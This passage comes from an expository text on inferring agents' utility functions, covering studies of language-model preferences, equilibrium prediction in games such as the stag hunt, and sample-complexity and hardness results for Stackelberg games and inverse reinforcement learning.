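| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Go | 7 | −13 | 11 | −29 |

With either function, the best action is to go if the other driver goes less than 20% of the time, to slow down between 20% and 50%, and to stop above that. A learner who watched both drivers take their best action at every level of risk would not see a difference. Suppose the road then ices over, making it impossible to slow down, and the other driver goes 30% of the time. Going is worth 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 13 = 1 to the bolder driver and 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 29 = −1 to the more cautious one, so one goes and the other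 stops. The moderator could have discovered this difference before the road iced over by recommending "stop" at a 30% risk. Under the response rule that Alanqary and colleagues assume, the bolder driver would sometimes have gone anyway, and the more cautious one never would.

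## Does a fitted utility function predict behaviour in new situations?

The main reason to infer a utility function is to predict choices the learner has not seen. Some of these resemble the observed choices much more than others do. Once a supplier has estimated a customer's weights on price and speed, it can predict which of two unfamiliar deals the customer will pick. It could also try to predict whether the customer will spend an afternoon phoning other suppliers for a better deal. Weights that get the first prediction right may be useless for the second, because picking a deal from a list takes no effort and so doesn't show how much effort the customer would put into finding a better one.

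Language models are convenient for testing both kinds of prediction. A researcher can give the same model thousands of choices, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. The researcher can then give the model a different task.

### Preferences over 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected only some of them, concentrating on those likely to be most informative.

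The fit uses a *random utility model*, which resembles the logit rule but gives each outcome its own amount of noise. Whenever the model compares two outcomes, the utility of each is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so 69% of the time.

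The program presented each pair in both orders, because some models favour an option because of its position. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so the fit treats the model as indifferent between them. That is reasonable for ranking outcomes, but knowing the order of the options would help predict the answer to a particular question.

Mazeika and colleagues then checked whether the preferences were coherent. If a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, no utility function can represent its choices. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced cycles in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also described the larger models' preferences more accurately than the smaller models'. The larger models' utility for a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results.

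One test used open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a language model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in the models "in a meaningful sense" and that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

Some of the fitted utilities were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This would matter greatly if the same utilities determined how a model allocates medical aid. But in the museum question, the model is still saying what it would do, so its answer is weak evidence of what it does when carrying out a task.

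They also found that a simple formula could recover the utilities from a model's internal activity. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a similar experiment with 10,000 tasks and explains why such evidence is ambiguous. If a model prefers maths problems, the formula may only be detecting that a task is a maths problem.

### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four sets of outcomes. Three sets were about saving lives, with one set each for people of various religions, people of various nationalities, and animals of various species. The fourth set was political policies.

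The first test repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues, leaving 5% of the pairs out of the fitting. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices in the held-out pairs on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome set. The rankings were also sensible, since saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

The main experiment then worked as follows:

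1. The program picked one outcome from the top third of a model's ranking and one from the bottom third of the same set.
2. It asked the model to do the same writing task twice, as an entry in a competition. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese.
3. One prompt promised that a sponsor would fund the high-ranked outcome if the entry won. The other promised the low-ranked outcome.
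4. Three other language models compared the two entries, in both orders, without seeing the promises. The majority verdict counted.

If the fitted utilities motivated the models, the entries written for the preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. No combination of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts:

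| Prompt | Compared with | Wins for the first prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for great effort | Same prompt without the request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome | Ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

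The judges could detect better work, since direct requests for effort made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. These requests made essays 17 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added 0.3 words. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes ended in a tie.

Larger differences in utility didn't reliably raise the win rate either. The 10% of comparisons with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate didn't rise steadily across the other groups. Letting the models reason before writing essays had no effect.

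The 51.2% alone would not show that the models were indifferent to the outcomes, because saving one life is still better than saving none, and an agent that cared about lives might do its best in both cases. The last row of the table is stronger evidence. The effort test showed that the models could do better than they did with an ordinary prompt, yet they did no better than usual even for the outcomes they ranked highly. Some low-ranked policies, such as a national ban on abortion, may also have been worse than nothing by a model's own ranking, in which case a model acting on that ranking should have tried to lose.

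Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives. But the offer may not have been credible, because the prompt simply mentions a sponsor and the model cannot check that the sponsor exists or will pay. A person promised a prize by a stranger might also write the same essay whatever the prize. Quality dropped when the promised outcome was harmful, which shows that the models didn't ignore the promises altogether. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, so the drop may be a learned reaction to harmful text that doesn't depend on whether the offer is credible. The prompt also told the models to focus solely on the task, which may have weakened the incentive further. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models of the time because of the cost.

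Fitted preferences seem to predict some other behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their pattern of refusals, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is much more like choosing between two outcomes than writing a good incident report is.

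### Preferences revealed by medical decisions

A learner can also infer utilities from decisions made as part of a task. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave language models descriptions of patients and asked the models to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They then estimated the utilities of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions under the logit rule.

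Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the patient has a 20% chance of being ill, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing the illness and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for ruling it out, so deferring is the best choice at 0.5. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss from ruling it out falls to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and that becomes the best choice.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly what costs they would use, both in general and for particular patients. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the cheapest option under each set of costs:

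| Model | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The inferred costs described the decisions better for every model, although for Llama the advantage over the costs stated for the patient was under one percentage point. Yamin and colleagues appear to have scored the inferred costs on the same decisions they used for fitting, which would bias the comparison in favour of those costs. This bias is probably small, because they fitted only three numbers. But some models deferred almost every time in some settings, so a rule that always predicts "defer" would also do well there.

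The experiments with changed prompts are a better test of prediction. When Yamin and colleagues told a model which costs to use, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. In another experiment, they gave the model the correct probability of illness and predicted its decisions by combining that probability with the costs they had already inferred. The correlation was then −0.26, meaning that larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones.

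The models behaved as if deferring carried a larger penalty once the prompt stated a probability. Re-estimating the penalties from the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, but a learner can't do that before seeing those decisions. The patients and available actions were the same as before, so adding one number to the prompt was enough to make the old utility function fail.

### Two ways of asking for a price

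Changing the question can have a similar effect. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that judge what an item is worth to a user, based on the user's description of their preferences. An automated travel agent might use such judgments to choose a flight.

Suppose one flight costs $250 and another costs $300, and the model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for the first and $380 for the second. The user would gain $50 from the first flight and $80 from the second. If the model also estimates how much the second price must change to make the two offers equally good, the result should be a $30 increase. If the result is a $10 decrease, the two methods recommend different flights.

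Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times. They let every item have any value and assumed only that a dollar always counts the same. Even so, no single utility function could reproduce the average answers of any model. For five models, no function fit the answers in any of the nine combinations of product and user description. For Qwen 3.6 27B, none fit in four of the nine.

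Qwen had fewer failures, but its answers weren't necessarily more consistent. They probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to prove. On hotels, even the best-fitting utility function typically missed Qwen's average answers by 44.9% of the price, the largest error of the six models. The smallest hotel error was 18.9%. On flights and apartments, the six models' errors ranged from 1.6% to 6.1%.

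The two ways of asking gave significantly different estimates of an offer's value in 41.7% to 87.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model. They gave clearly opposite preferences between offers in only 2.1% to 12.5%.

This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4% accuracy. They fitted and tested their utilities on the same type of question, and their test only required ranking the two options in each pair correctly. A model can rank options consistently while giving inconsistent amounts. Ford and colleagues also studied judgments about a user's preferences, which may differ from the choices a model makes for itself. They had no human data for comparison, and people's stated prices also depend on how they are asked.

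### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

Some apparent failures of transfer may come from treating mistakes as preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated the two together. Their utility function has weights for the agent's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them, and an environmental outcome. Five further numbers describe how the agent decides:

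- how reliably it picks the better actions (the rationality parameter)
- how much it discounts the future
- how often it looks only one round ahead
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it chooses at random.

Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, made choices in 500 versions of each of three games. In the public goods game, each player can pay into a fund that benefits both. In the collective-risk game, both may lose money if they contribute too little. In the common-pool game, taking too much can destroy a shared resource. The models also took 15 one-off choice tests, most adapted from tests of people's preferences.

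With no instructions about what to value, the models gave their own and their partner's payoffs roughly equal weight in the choice tests. In the games, they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight. This difference can determine whether an agent contributes to a shared fund. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.4 per token, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. An agent that weights both payoffs equally gains 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 in utility per token, so it contributes all its tokens.

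The utilities from the choice tests therefore predicted behaviour in the games badly. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. Abels and colleagues made this comparison only in the last round, so a failure to plan ahead can't explain the difference.

Utilities fitted in the games were more useful. Each model had instructions to follow one of 23 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Abels and colleagues fitted a utility function to each model's behaviour in one game and used it, unchanged, to predict the model's behaviour in another. In most cases, the predictions were at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that assumed the model would follow its instructions perfectly. Utilities fitted in the collective-risk game best predicted behaviour in the other two, possibly because that game shares features with both.

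Abels and colleagues also transferred the five decision parameters, so the result doesn't show that the utilities alone carried over. The estimated utilities also varied between games. For agents instructed to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

### Predicting an equilibrium

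Abels and colleagues told each model what rule its partner would follow, so neither the model nor the researchers had to guess. Players usually don't know their partner's rule, so the usual way to predict play in a new game is to infer every player's utility function from the old game, then compute an equilibrium of the new game. This can fail even if the inferred utilities are exactly right.

The *stag hunt* is a simple example. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses these payoffs for each hunter:

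| Hunter's choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, for both to hunt hare, or for each to hunt stag with probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent between stag and hare. So a learner that knows the payoffs perfectly still has three different predictions. If it hunts stag because it expects the other player to do the same, but the other hunts hare, it gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by hunting hare.

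*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that players may settle on the equilibrium that stands out most, and it may stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. The equilibria also have different values, here 4, 2 and about 2.67 per hunter. With only one agent, all optimal policies have the same value, so a learner can judge the inferred utilities by how much value is lost by acting on them. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this measure doesn't carry over directly to games, because the value depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

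Now suppose the payoffs change to 5 each if both hunt stag, 3 each if both hunt hare, and 4 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag. A hunter who goes for stag alone still gets 0. Stag is now the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it more than 75% of the time, up from 67%, so cautious hunters might well switch to hare. But in the equilibrium where both hunters randomize, each hunts stag more often than before, with the probability rising from 67% to 75%.

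If the two hunters have always hunted stag, it is sensible to guess that they will continue. This guess relies on their past actions, as in policy reconstruction, because the payoffs alone are just as consistent with hunting hare. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) describes a general version of this approach, in which the learner applies the observed relation between conditions and actions to the changed conditions instead of computing a new equilibrium. The learner doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the players will select, but needs to have seen similar conditions before.

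The players may not reach an equilibrium. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) lists equilibrium play first among the assumptions that analysts make, often implicitly, when they use behaviour in one game to predict behaviour in another. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same language model played one-shot games without communicating, knowing that the other player was a copy. In most types of two-player game, commercially hosted models and several open-weight ones (models that anyone can download) scored above the Nash equilibrium baseline. Open-weight models scored below it when the two copies had to choose different actions or when each player preferred a different equilibrium. Most models also scored below it in team games with three actions. A forecast that assumed equilibrium play would therefore have predicted scores that were too low in some games and too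 high in others.

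## How many observations and how much computing time are needed?

Suppose the other agent plays rock with a fixed probability p, and the learner wants an estimate within 0.1 of p with 95% confidence. The number of rounds it needs is about

N = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.1²

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the average that covers 95% of a bell curve. This comes to 96 rounds if p is 0.5, but only 35 if p is 0.9. Since the learner doesn't know p in advance, it should plan for 96.

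Increasing accuracy takes many more rounds than increasing confidence. Cutting the error to 0.01 takes 9,604 rounds, while raising the confidence to 99% takes only 166. Proofs often use Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that holds for every p and doesn't rely on the bell curve. It gives 185 rounds for the original error and confidence, nearly twice as many as the learner needs.

### The cost of contexts

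If the other agent's move depends on what happened before, the learner needs 96 observations of every context. In rock-paper-scissors, the last k rounds give 9ᵏ contexts:

| What the other agent's move depends on | Contexts | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 96 |
| The learner's last move | 3 | 288 |
| The last round | 9 | 864 |
| The last two rounds | 81 | 7,776 |
| The last three rounds | 729 | 69,984 |
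| The last five rounds | 59,049 | 5.7 million |

At ten seconds per round, 70,000 rounds would take eight days without a break. Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each estimate separately, so up to about 36 of the 729 estimates for rock would be off by more than 0.1. Being 95% confident that all 729 are within 0.1 takes about 400 observations per context, or 290,000 rounds.

A learner can reduce these numbers by assuming that the contexts have something in common. A table with a separate row for each of the 729 contexts has 1,458 free numbers, two per row. If the learner instead assumes that each of the six moves in the last three rounds shifts the odds of the next move by a fixed amount, whatever the other five were, the model has only 26 free numbers. The observations needed grow roughly in proportion to the free numbers, so about 1,300 rounds might be enough. A suitable strategy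 library can reduce the number of rounds even further, as the Leduc tests showed.

The saving depends on the assumption being right. For example, the 26-number model can't fit a player who repeats winning moves, even with more rounds of data, because winning depends on the combination of both players' moves.

#### Rare contexts and rare actions

The figures in the table also assume all contexts come up equally often. Suppose the learner plays at random, and the other agent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Each context in which the other agent has just played three rocks comes up about once in 125 rounds, so 96 observations take about 12,000 rounds. Each context in which it has just played three papers comes up about once in 3,375 rounds, so 96 observations take about 324,000 rounds.

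In this game the learner can ignore the rare contexts, because it loses at most a couple of points every few thousand rounds by getting them wrong. A self-driving car, however, has to predict how other drivers will react to an ambulance, even though it rarely encounters one. The number of rounds needed therefore depends largely on which rare contexts the learner has to predict correctly.

Rare actions are also hard to learn. If a poker player bluffs 1% of the time in some situation, a learner that predicts no bluffs is within 0.1 of the true probability. The learner needs 299 observations of that situation for a 95% chance of seeing even one bluff. Estimating the 1% rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 38,000 observations, compared with 384 for an action that the player takes half the time.

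### Probing a follower who makes mistakes

A learner needs this kind of relative accuracy to infer utilities under the logit rule, which links ratios of probabilities to differences in utility. Sometimes the learner can choose the situations it observes. In a *Stackelberg game*, the learner moves first by committing to a policy, and the other agent, called the *follower*, sees the policy and responds. A shop that posts its prices and watches what people buy is in roughly this position. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, work out how many responses the learner must see to recover the follower's utilities.

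They find that a follower's mistakes help reveal how much more it values one action than another. Suppose the rationality parameter λ is 8 and a follower with two actions takes the first 69% of the time. The natural logarithm of 69/31 is 0.8, so the first action must be worth 0.8/8 = 0.1 more to the follower. A follower that never made mistakes would take the better action every time, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 0.9.

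Wu and colleagues give an example in which this matters a great deal. Each cell shows the learner's payoff, then the follower's:

| Learner's action | Follower takes action 1 | Follower takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Action 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfect follower always takes action 2, so the learner should also take action 2 and earn 1.1. The learner would never find out how close the follower was to choosing differently. A follower with a λ of 8 takes action 1 31% of the time, so on average the learner would lose 29.9 by taking action 2 and earn 31.6 by taking action 1.

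Too many mistakes are unhelpful, though, because the choices become nearly random. The next table shows how many choices a learner needs to estimate a utility difference of 0.3 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, if it already knows λ:

| λ | Share of choices that are mistakes | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 6,300 |
| 4 | 23% | 540 |
| 8 | 8% | 310 |
| 16 | 0.8% | 740 |

At a λ of 32, the follower makes a mistake about once in 15,000 choices, so the learner has to observe about that many choices to see one. Wu and colleagues cite experiments that estimate people's λ at between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. If those estimates apply here, people make mistakes at a rate that is fairly convenient for the learner.

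#### The bound

For a whole game, Wu and colleagues prove that the number of responses the learner needs is proportional to

m × log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of actions the learner has, and n the number the follower has.
- δ is the accepted chance of failure.
- ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any of its actions, across all the policies the learner tries.
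- ε sets the accuracy. The recovered utilities are off by an average of ε/λ, ignoring amounts that don't affect the follower's choices.

The simplest plan that achieves this is to play each of the m actions many times and record the responses. Playing each action reveals one row of the follower's utilities, which explains the factor m. The logarithm appears because all the estimates must be right at the same time, and ρ appears because the rarest response takes longest to measure.

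Consider a case where each player has ten actions, λ is 8, the follower's rarest response has a probability ρ of 0.05, and the chance of failure is 5%. Reaching an average error of 0.05 then takes about 9,500 responses, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves out. Lowering ρ to 0.001 raises the figure to 475,000.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated games, using up to ten million responses. Most of the games had ten actions per player. The error grew almost in proportion to either player's number of actions. Repeating ten simple policies gave much better estimates than spreading the same number of responses over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 policies.

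Knowing the structure of the payoffs helped here too. In a security game, an attacker chooses one of several targets, and its payoff depends only on which target it attacks and how likely the defender is to guard that target. With ten targets, this structure reduces the number of unknowns from 100 to 20, and the estimates improved significantly faster.

When a follower hardly ever made mistakes, Wu and colleagues mixed each of the learner's actions with a random policy to look for situations where the follower was less sure what to do. This helped, but the estimates still got worse as λ grew. The simulated followers all obeyed the logit rule exactly, with a λ that the learner knew. Real customers or attackers may not, so the bound is probably optimistic for them.

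### Probing a perfect follower

A perfect follower can be easier to learn from than a logit follower. If the learner has only two actions, its policy is a single number, the probability of the first action. Suppose the follower switches to a different response when this probability passes some threshold. The learner can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, as the navigation app did at the crossing, and ten responses are enough to locate it to within a thousandth. No learner could do this with a logit follower, because its response probabilities change gradually.

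Learning gets harder with more actions. The learner's possible policies then form a space with many dimensions, which the follower's best responses divide into regions with flat borders. The learner can find the borders by repeated halving, but only between regions it already knows. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) points out that an undiscovered region may lie in any corner of a known one. For example, a burglar might try the skylight only if the guards spend nearly all their time at one particular door. The learner therefore has to check every corner, and the paper proves that in the worst case the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of actions.

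Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found that Peng and colleagues' own method could fail in some games. It could also need exponentially many responses for a different reason, because it placed no limit on how finely it had to divide a line while halving. Their corrected method needs a number of responses that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

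n² × (m⁷ × L × log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m))

where L is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff, ζ is the chance of failure, and C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from m + n. This last term limits the number of corners. It is 66 if the learner has two actions and the follower ten, 184,756 if both have ten, and about 140 billion if both have twenty.

The exponential bound is probably loose for prediction. The learner needs to check every corner only if it must be certain that it has found its best policy. Regions that are hard to find are usually small, so a learner that misses one will still correctly predict the follower's responses to almost every policy.

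The exception is a game in which only the small region gives the learner any payoff. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, construct such games for a learner who meets a follower with different, hidden payoffs each round. The follower's responses outside the region are the same wherever the region is, so the learner has to search blindly through about 2^(2L) possible places. With 32-bit payoffs (L = 32), that is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, even though the game has only a few actions. If the learner finds out after each round which payoffs the follower had, the problem becomes manageable.

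*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (2023) shows that when payoffs are linear in d features, reducing the average loss to ε can take on the order of (1/ε)^((d−2)/2) rounds. With ten features and a target loss of 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds. The learner has little chance to explore because the follower always plays its best response.

### Observing play at equilibrium

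Often the learner can only watch the players act. Barbara and colleagues study one such case, in which a learner sees two players repeatedly draw their actions from the same equilibrium and wants to estimate the feasible set of payoffs. Without further assumptions, no number of observations is enough, because a very rare action can change the feasible set abruptly, as the occasional coffee did in the tea drinker example.

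In their two-action example, player B always takes the same action, and player A chooses between actions 1 and 2, with payoffs from −1 to 1. If A never takes action 1, payoffs of −1 for action 1 and 1 for action 2 fit perfectly. If A takes action 1 with a tiny probability π, the nearest payoffs that fit are 0 and 0, so both are off by 1, half the range. But the learner can't tell these cases apart until it sees A take action 1. A 95% chance of seeing that takes 299 observations if π is 0.01, and about 3 million if π is one in a million. Since π could be smaller still, no fixed number of observations is enough for the learner to be confident of its answer.

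The problem becomes solvable if every action that the players use at all has a probability of at least π_min. The number of observations is then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where n is the number of actions per player. The error ε is the greatest distance between any payoffs in one of the two sets, true or estimated, and the nearest payoffs in the other. The first term is the time it takes to see every action that the players use, and the second is the cost of estimating how often they use them.

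With ten actions, a π_min of 0.01, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the two terms are about 300 and 1,300. If π_min is 0.0001, the first term rises to about 30,000 and is much larger than the second. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Plain counting achieves this rate if the learner keeps every set of payoffs for which the observed frequencies are an equilibrium.

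About 1,600 observations are enough for a learner who only watches to estimate the feasible set for a game with 200 unknown payoffs, though that set still includes the game in which every payoff is zero. Wu and colleagues' method needs thousands of observations to recover 100 payoffs, but its learner probes the follower and gets the follower's actual utilities, up to amounts that don't affect the follower's choices.

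#### Players who are slightly off

The learner can instead assume that the players are only close to an equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain more than α by switching. This removes the sudden jump between the two cases, but changes the second term to (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α). With α = 0.01, that term rises from 1,300 observations to 130,000.

The extra observations are needed because of actions that the players take with probability close to α. If A takes an inferior action with probability p, and that action is worse by g, then A loses p × g on average. This loss can be at most α, so g can be at most α/p. With an α of 0.01, g can be as high as 2, the largest possible gap, if p is 0.005, but only 1.54 if p is 0.0065. The learner must therefore distinguish an action that A takes 5 times in 1,000 from one that A takes 6.5 times in 1,000.

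Barbara and colleagues describe their analysis as independent of the particular game, so the formulas cover the hardest cases. If the players use only two or three of their ten actions, the learner probably needs fewer observations. The requirement to see each action at least once is much less likely to be stricter than necessary, since no method can learn from an action that never appears. The formulas also assume that the players' policies stay fixed, and the two fictitious players in the earlier match would violate that assumption in every long run of rocks.

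### Longer tasks

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner also needs to know where each action leads. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this cost by assuming that the learner already knows the other agent's policy and can try any action in any situation. They prove that in the worst case, every method for estimating the feasible set of rewards needs an average of at least

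(1/512) × (H²SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples, where H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. The parts of the formula have different causes:

- *SA* is the number of combinations of a situation and an action. The learner has to sample each of them.
- *H²* appears because an action affects what happens on all later steps, so the learner must know its results about H times more precisely. As with rock, that takes H² times as many samples.
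- *1/ε²* is the usual price of accuracy.
- *log(1/δ)* is the usual price of confidence.
- *S/5* appears because an action could lead to any of the S situations, each with its own unknown probability.

If the effects of actions change from step to step, H² becomes H³ and the constant becomes 1/1024, because the learner needs separate estimates for each step.

For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, 20 steps, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.03, the formula gives about 680,000 samples, or 6.8 million if the effects change over time.

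Metelli and colleagues also prove that sampling every combination equally often is as good as any other method in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. But in the grid example, their guarantee for this method requires about 150 billion samples, over 200,000 times the lower bound. So the theory shows how the number of samples needed grows with the size of the task, but it is of little use for planning an experiment.

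Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary grid, where a move leads to one of at most five squares rather than any of 100. A learner that already has a map, or knows the rules of chess, avoids this work entirely.

The number of observations needed also depends on what the learner has to find. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) considers a learner that needs just one reward function that leads to the agent's policy. The lower bound for this task grows as S × log(S), where S is the number of situations. The lower bound for finding the whole feasible set grows as S² when S is large.

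Extra assumptions about the rewards can make the task harder. Suppose an agent can choose between two roads. The first leads to town X with probability 0.501 and otherwise to town Y, while the second leads to each town half the time. If the agent always takes the first road and cares only about where it ends up, it must like X at least as much as Y. But a learner that estimates the probability at 0.499 will draw the opposite conclusion, and it takes about a million samples to estimate a probability this precisely. If the agent might also like the first road for its own sake, this small error hardly matters. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that the feasible set can change abruptly when rewards depend only on the situation.

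### Computing time

Counting takes almost no computing time, since each round adds one to a single count. It also needs little storage if the learner stores only contexts that have occurred. Each round adds at most one context, so after 10,000 rounds the table has at most 10,000 rows, however many past rounds a context covers. A full table for the last ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors would have 3.5 billion contexts and take up about 42 gigabytes. Methods that store many patterns per round need more time and storage. ELPH stores 127 patterns per event, and this would rise to over a million with a memory of 20 observations.

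Models take longer to update if the learner can't do it with a single addition. If the learner refits the model to the whole record after every round, it processes about 50 million observations over a game of 10,000 rounds. If it refits only when the record has doubled in length, it processes about 16,000. The model is then sometimes out of date, which matters little if the other agent's policy is fixed. A faster fitting method also helps, as OISR did in the negotiation tests.

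In utility reconstruction, the learner may also have to work out what an agent with each candidate utility function would do in order to test that candidate. If this planning takes one second per candidate and the learner tests 1,000 candidates, each update takes about 17 minutes. The inequality methods described earlier avoid most of this computation.

In a game, the planning step may require computing an equilibrium, and no known method always finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues note that an equilibrium of logit choices is just as hard to compute, so fitting utilities this way is generally impractical in large games. Their method avoids this difficulty by using exact formulas that work only for two players with two actions each.

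This difficulty also casts doubt on the assumption that real players are at a Nash equilibrium, since they would have to find it first. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) drops the assumption for this reason. Its learner offers payments and sends signals to agents who are still learning, and infers their utilities from how they respond.

#### Explaining an equilibrium is easier than finding one

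*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) shows that finding utilities that explain a given equilibrium can be much easier than computing an equilibrium from given utilities, because it requires solving only linear inequalities like those for the supplier's customer.

The number of utilities can still be enormous. Twenty players with two actions each have over a million possible combinations of actions, and each player could value every combination differently. But if a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of three neighbours, 16 numbers describe all its payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that a learner who knows such a structure can find suitable utilities in polynomial time for many common kinds of game, including traffic networks in which each driver's delay depends on how many others use the same roads. Observed frequencies rarely form an exact equilibrium,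 so in practice the learner would have to allow for small violations of the equilibrium conditions, as Feik and colleagues do.

If the learner must also discover who affects whom, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier. The proof uses 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each variable is true or false, and each clause lists three conditions, such as "x is true, y is false, or z is true", at least one of which must hold. Kuleshov and Schrijvers turn the puzzle into a series of games:

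1. Each variable becomes a player with two actions, "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a game.
2. In each game, the three players named in the clause take the actions that the clause mentions. In the example, x and z play "true" and y plays "false".
3. An extra player affects exactly one of these three, and the learner has to work out which.
4. The players' utilities are the same in all the games, and the construction forces each player to have a strict preference between its actions when the extra player affects it. That player therefore can't be the affected one both in a game where it plays "true" and in another where it plays "false".

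A consistent choice of affected players thus gives a solution to the puzzle, and vice versa. A fast method for finding the structure would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

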